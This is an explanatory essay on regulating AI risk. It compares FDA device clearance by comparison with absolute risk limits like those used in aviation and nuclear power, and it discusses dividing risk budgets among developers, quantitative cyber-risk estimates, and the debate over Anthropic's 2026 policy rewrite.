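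Recall rates can understate the harm caused by AI devices. RAPS (2025) reports that 43 of 903 AI devices cleared through August 2024 (4.8%) had been recalled, on average 1.2 years after clearance. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. But many of these devices are too new to have a long record, and a program that misses some tumours may never be recalled. A trial could reveal such errors, but few manufacturers have run one. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, which summarises a study from August 2026, reports that only 3 of 1,059 cleared AI devices in radiology had registered *prospective* trials, which follow patients forward in time.

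### The case for the device system

A 510(k) application must name a predicate, but the FDA can also require laboratory tests or clinical data, and it can attach special controls to a type of device. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that an application for an AI device may include clinical studies and documentation of its software and cybersecurity. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, who are critical of predicate creep, agree that testing usually keeps small changes under control. They worry more about how little of the evidence is public. They cite an earlier study of robotic surgery in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data.

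The FDA, an outside regulator, decides whether a device manufacturer's predicate is suitable. Most AI developers choose their own reference model and judge the result themselves, so their comparisons are easier to game. Medical devices also have a defined purpose, while a general-purpose model can do too many things for one comparison to cover.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the process. In 2011, the Institute concluded that substantial equivalence could not ensure that devices were safe and effective, and it recommended scrapping the process. Shapiro, a lawyer at a Washington firm, disagrees. He argues that comparison makes decisions efficient and predictable and lets the standard adapt as technology improves. He thinks the process needs reform, including a better public database, but remains the right approach for most devices.

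His best argument comes from the system's history. Congress meant comparison to play a minor, temporary part and expected the FDA to regulate moderate-risk devices mainly through performance standards, which would have been absolute limits. But the FDA took 14 years just to classify the devices already on sale, and it issued very few standards. This is good evidence that one agency could not write separate limits for hundreds of types of device, but weaker evidence that the devices the FDA cleared by comparison were safe.

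## When does an absolute limit work better, and can the two be combined?

The FDA wrote few absolute standards for medical devices, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have relied on them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collected such figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and asked whether AI developers could use the same kind of limit.

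### How to set the limit

A regulator first has to decide how much harm is tolerable. The tolerable probability usually falls as the severity rises. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests writing limits in the form "X% chance of Y harm". In its illustration, an 85% chance of slight harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of slight harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might not.

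An absolute limit stays fixed once it is set, but regulators have no formula for choosing it. They sometimes look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits, but mostly they seem to copy one another. Many limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities that differ by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

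The regulator then needs a risk model, which links an AI model's abilities to the harm. Suppose a government tolerates a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year, and they think one in 1,000 of the attackers who complete a key laboratory task would go on to cause such a disaster. If $s$ is the share of attackers who complete the task with the model's help, the limit requires

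$$10 \times s \times 0.001 \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad s \le 10\%$$

A developer can estimate $s$ in a trial, so the limit on deaths has become a capability threshold. If there could be as many as 20 attempts a year, the threshold drops to 5%. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for this reason, and a larger one where measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe.

Finally, an absolute limit needs a rule for what happens when the estimate is too high. In the simplest version, the developer adds safeguards, estimates the risk again, and doesn't release the model until it passes. Many industries use two limits. Nobody may go ahead if the risk is above the upper limit. If it is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The two British nuclear figures work this way.

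The rule also has to specify which estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose the best estimate of a yearly risk is 0.05%, the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 0.5%, and the limit is 0.1%. The model meets the limit if the regulator uses the best estimate but exceeds it if the regulator uses the top of the range. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a cautious regulator can use the upper bound, and one who wants to avoid unnecessary requirements can use the lower bound. With a range this wide, the choice of bound affects whether the model passes more than halving or doubling the limit would.

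### Dividing a limit among developers

In the invented example of a yearly disaster, the ceiling of 1.5% didn't show which company had to cut back. The risk without modern AI was 1.0%, which leaves about 0.5 percentage points for AI. If five developers share this equally, each gets about 0.1 points. More exactly, if their risks are independent, each developer's share $p$ satisfies

$$(1 - 0.010)(1 - p)^5 = 1 - 0.015$$

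which makes $p$ about 0.101%. Simple division is accurate enough when the risks are this small.

The new release in that example added 0.2 points, twice its developer's entire share. The older models had already added 0.8 points, so some other developers were over their shares too. The shares therefore show which developers have to cut back.

A regulator who uses shares should count against each developer's share the risk its models would pose on their own, rather than the amount by which the total would fall if it stopped. In the example of three developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system that is probably fatal, each could say that stopping would remove only 2.88 percentage points of risk. But each would pose a 72% risk on its own, which is more than any sensible share would allow. Adding up stand-alone risks can overstate the total, for instance if the same attacker could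 use any of three models. It can understate the total only when the harm takes two models used together.

Somebody also has to decide how to divide the allowance. Equal shares are simple, but a company with a billion users may deserve a different share from one with a million. Under an equal split, a sixth developer would reduce each share from 0.101% to 0.084%. Each share may also need to be divided by type of harm. US rules for rocket launches once did this, with separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later merged the three into a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total almost unchanged.

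If a regulator skips the division and simply gives every company the same cap, the total can still be enormous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk from each leading company, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors as the judges. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. If five companies each used the whole allowance, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be

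$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports that in the project's worked example, capping each company's risk reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgements, not measurements. The cap would be a great improvement, but 40% is still far above what regulators of aircraft or reactors would tolerate.

### Where fixed limits have the advantage

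The main advantage of an absolute limit is that a careless competitor can't loosen it. It also allows a regulator to conclude that the present situation is already unacceptable, as it was in the invented example even before the new release. Even an accurate comparison with the available models couldn't have shown this. Caputo and colleagues make the related point that company policies usually cover one developer's models at a time, although society bears the combined risk from all developers' models.

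Koessler and colleagues add two practical advantages. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it measured was acceptable. Limits in common units, such as expected deaths, also let a company compare different kinds of danger and spend its safety budget where it helps most. Capability thresholds set separately for biology and hacking may permit much more risk in one than in the other without anyone noticing.

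All of this depends on estimating the risk. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommended using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

### How good are the estimates now?

Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating the probability of accidents that have never happened. In 1975, the US *Reactor Safety Study* broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller failures of pumps, valves and operators, gave each a probability, and combined them. This works if engineers can list the ways a system fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that they can't do this for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of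 the art" risk modelling from developers, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

Hacking is the most promising area, because criminals already do it constantly and there are records of the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware against small firms. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, first with little or no AI and then with AI of a given ability. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm.

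Nine human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one of these models. Language models playing experts supplied the rest, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The human experts' estimates varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. The language models often gave lower quantities and were less uncertain than the humans. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are still useful because events can prove them wrong much more easily than a prediction that AI will "significantly" help criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damage that never appears in the yearly figures.

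*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares estimated harm with an absolute limit. It starts from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates the extra damage if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. The limit is $1 billion of extra damage a year, a figure borrowed from California's SB 53. To stay below it, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access, which implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of extra damage a year.

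The result is proportional to the starting figure, so it would be about $13 billion at the bottom of the interval and over $130 billion at the top. Public access fails by a wide margin at both ends. The conclusion about restricted access is much less certain, because it depends on how well a developer can keep criminals out, and Anterola and colleagues had to choose those inputs themselves. The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the statute's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $67 billion could be the total from a great many ordinary frauds.

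Partly for this reason, their proposed threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rather than on the dollar estimates. No model from before 2026 had completed the whole attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A developer would need stronger safeguards once a model's success rate was distinguishable from zero. The computing budget would be fixed in advance, because success rises with computing power. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero.

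Anterola and colleagues found the evidence for biology too thin to support any numerical limit. Estimates for loss of control are even weaker, because there are no past cases to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* runs its calculations with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and again with 25%, and treats both figures as assumptions.

Ziosi and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how to add different risks together. A developer might find a high risk of cyberattacks, a low risk of biological attacks and an unknown risk of discrimination. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the model or a gain elsewhere could make up for it, as the French transport rule allows.

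Absolute estimates are therefore more useful when a model is far from the limit. A tenfold error in the estimate doesn't change the verdict on a model that exceeds the limit by a factor of 67, but it makes the calculation almost worthless for a model within a factor of two of the limit.

### Karnofsky's argument against going it alone

A company can adopt an absolute limit by itself, as Anthropic did until its 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, argues that it was a mistake for a single company to bind itself this way. He still thinks that keeping risks low would take regulation of the whole industry.

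Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Under the old promise, the company would then have had to protect its models against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or severely restricting the models' use. The earlier goal of making it hard to trick models into helping with biological weapons had been ambitious but achievable, and the policy had pushed many departments to work on it. Karnofsky thinks a goal that nobody expects to reach doesn't motivate people in the same way.

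It also distorts their judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have cost Anthropic an enormous amount, so Karnofsky felt great pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

Next, he describes a long period in which a developer can't show that the risk is low and can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic was still in this position more than nine months after it tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4. Even a large randomised trial had not given it compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at this stage would look alarmist, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify in advance when.

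Gan's model helps to show that the fear of falling behind depends on how productive safety research is. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that a leading company would need 18 months at full speed to build AI that dominates top human experts, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the company stopped. The company therefore has at most 30 months to finish and stay ahead. Without further protection, the final AI would carry about 57 times the risk allowed by the monthly cap, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take at least 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, with all the company's computing power on safety research. The company can respect the cap and stay ahead only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and even that may not be enough. Nobody has measured this productivity, so neither Karnofsky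 nor his critics can say how far a cap would set a company back.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI see merit on both sides. A pause would be a credible sign that a company thinks the danger is serious, and it could prompt governments to act. They doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has. But they too prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its exception for careless competitors, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

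Other critics care more about the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since the company had promised not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

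Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is persuasive, but it doesn't mean the limit has to be dropped. Any limit that costs a company money gives it a reason to report a low figure. Koessler and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate outside assessors about each step so that no one assessor controls the result. A company that relies on marginal risk has the same incentive, because it benefits from calling its own contribution small. Having someone outside the company measure the risk would help under either standard.

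His objection about acting alone is harder to answer while there is no common limit. The signatories of a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) want the leading laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. Such a framework would meet his objection if every important competitor joined, but he doubts they would cooperate.

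### Four ways to combine the standards

Each of these combinations fixes a different weakness, and they differ most in how much somebody has to know about the total risk.

| Combination | Who would have to measure the total | Failure it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline fixed at a past date | Nobody; each developer measures what its own models add | New releases raise the baseline |
| A relative test under an absolute cap | Outside assessors, for the reference model and then at intervals | The reference model is itself unsafe |
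| Publication of both figures | Each developer for its own models, and a public body for the industry | A company reports only the more flattering figure |
| A cumulative risk budget | A regulator with access to every developer's estimates | Small risks from many developers add up |

The fixed date is the easiest to adopt. A company could promise, for example, that its models will never raise novices' success at a dangerous task by more than 10 percentage points over what they could do with the tools of 2023. Koessler and colleagues generally favour limits on the increase for dangers that existed before AI, because a developer can't be held responsible for every cyberattack in the world. A competitor's release would not change such a limit, but the risk it added would not count towards the limit either. If ten companies each had an allowance of 0.3 points and each added 0.2 points to the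 1.0% disaster risk in the invented example, they would all comply while the risk tripled. The tools of 2023 will also become harder to recreate for a control group, and a limit on success rates doesn't account for any increase in the number of people who try.

Combining a relative test with a cap saves effort, because assessors estimate the full risk of one model and the developer then only has to show that later models are no worse. The EU's rule on safe reference models works roughly like this, though the developer judges whether the reference is acceptable. If the test permits small increases, developers should compare each new model with the fully assessed one, so that the increases don't add up unnoticed. Risk also needs to be checked against the cap regularly, since attackers can become more numerous or more skilled while the models stay the same. If a cap covers the whole industry's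 total risk and nobody divides it into shares, the first companies to release models can use it all up and leave no room for a safer latecomer.

Anthropic's risk reports already come close to publishing both figures, but Williams and Freund note that the company still largely assesses itself. A single developer also can't calculate the industry's total, because it doesn't know what its competitors have found. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the government accredit outside verifiers, receive confidential filings and publish an aggregate report every year, which could supply that total. Publication limits harm only if customers, voters or regulators respond to it.

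A cumulative budget is the only one of the four that limits the combined risk and assigns each developer a part of it. It is also the most demanding, because the regulator has to estimate every developer's risk on the same scale, set aside room for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and reduce the shares when a new company arrives. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction use up part of the total without being bound by it. A share would also be worth a lot of money, so companies would have strong reasons to understate their risk.

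Governments would probably have to choose the total. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. The 166 experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. No institution could enforce a common limit yet. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that all developers share.
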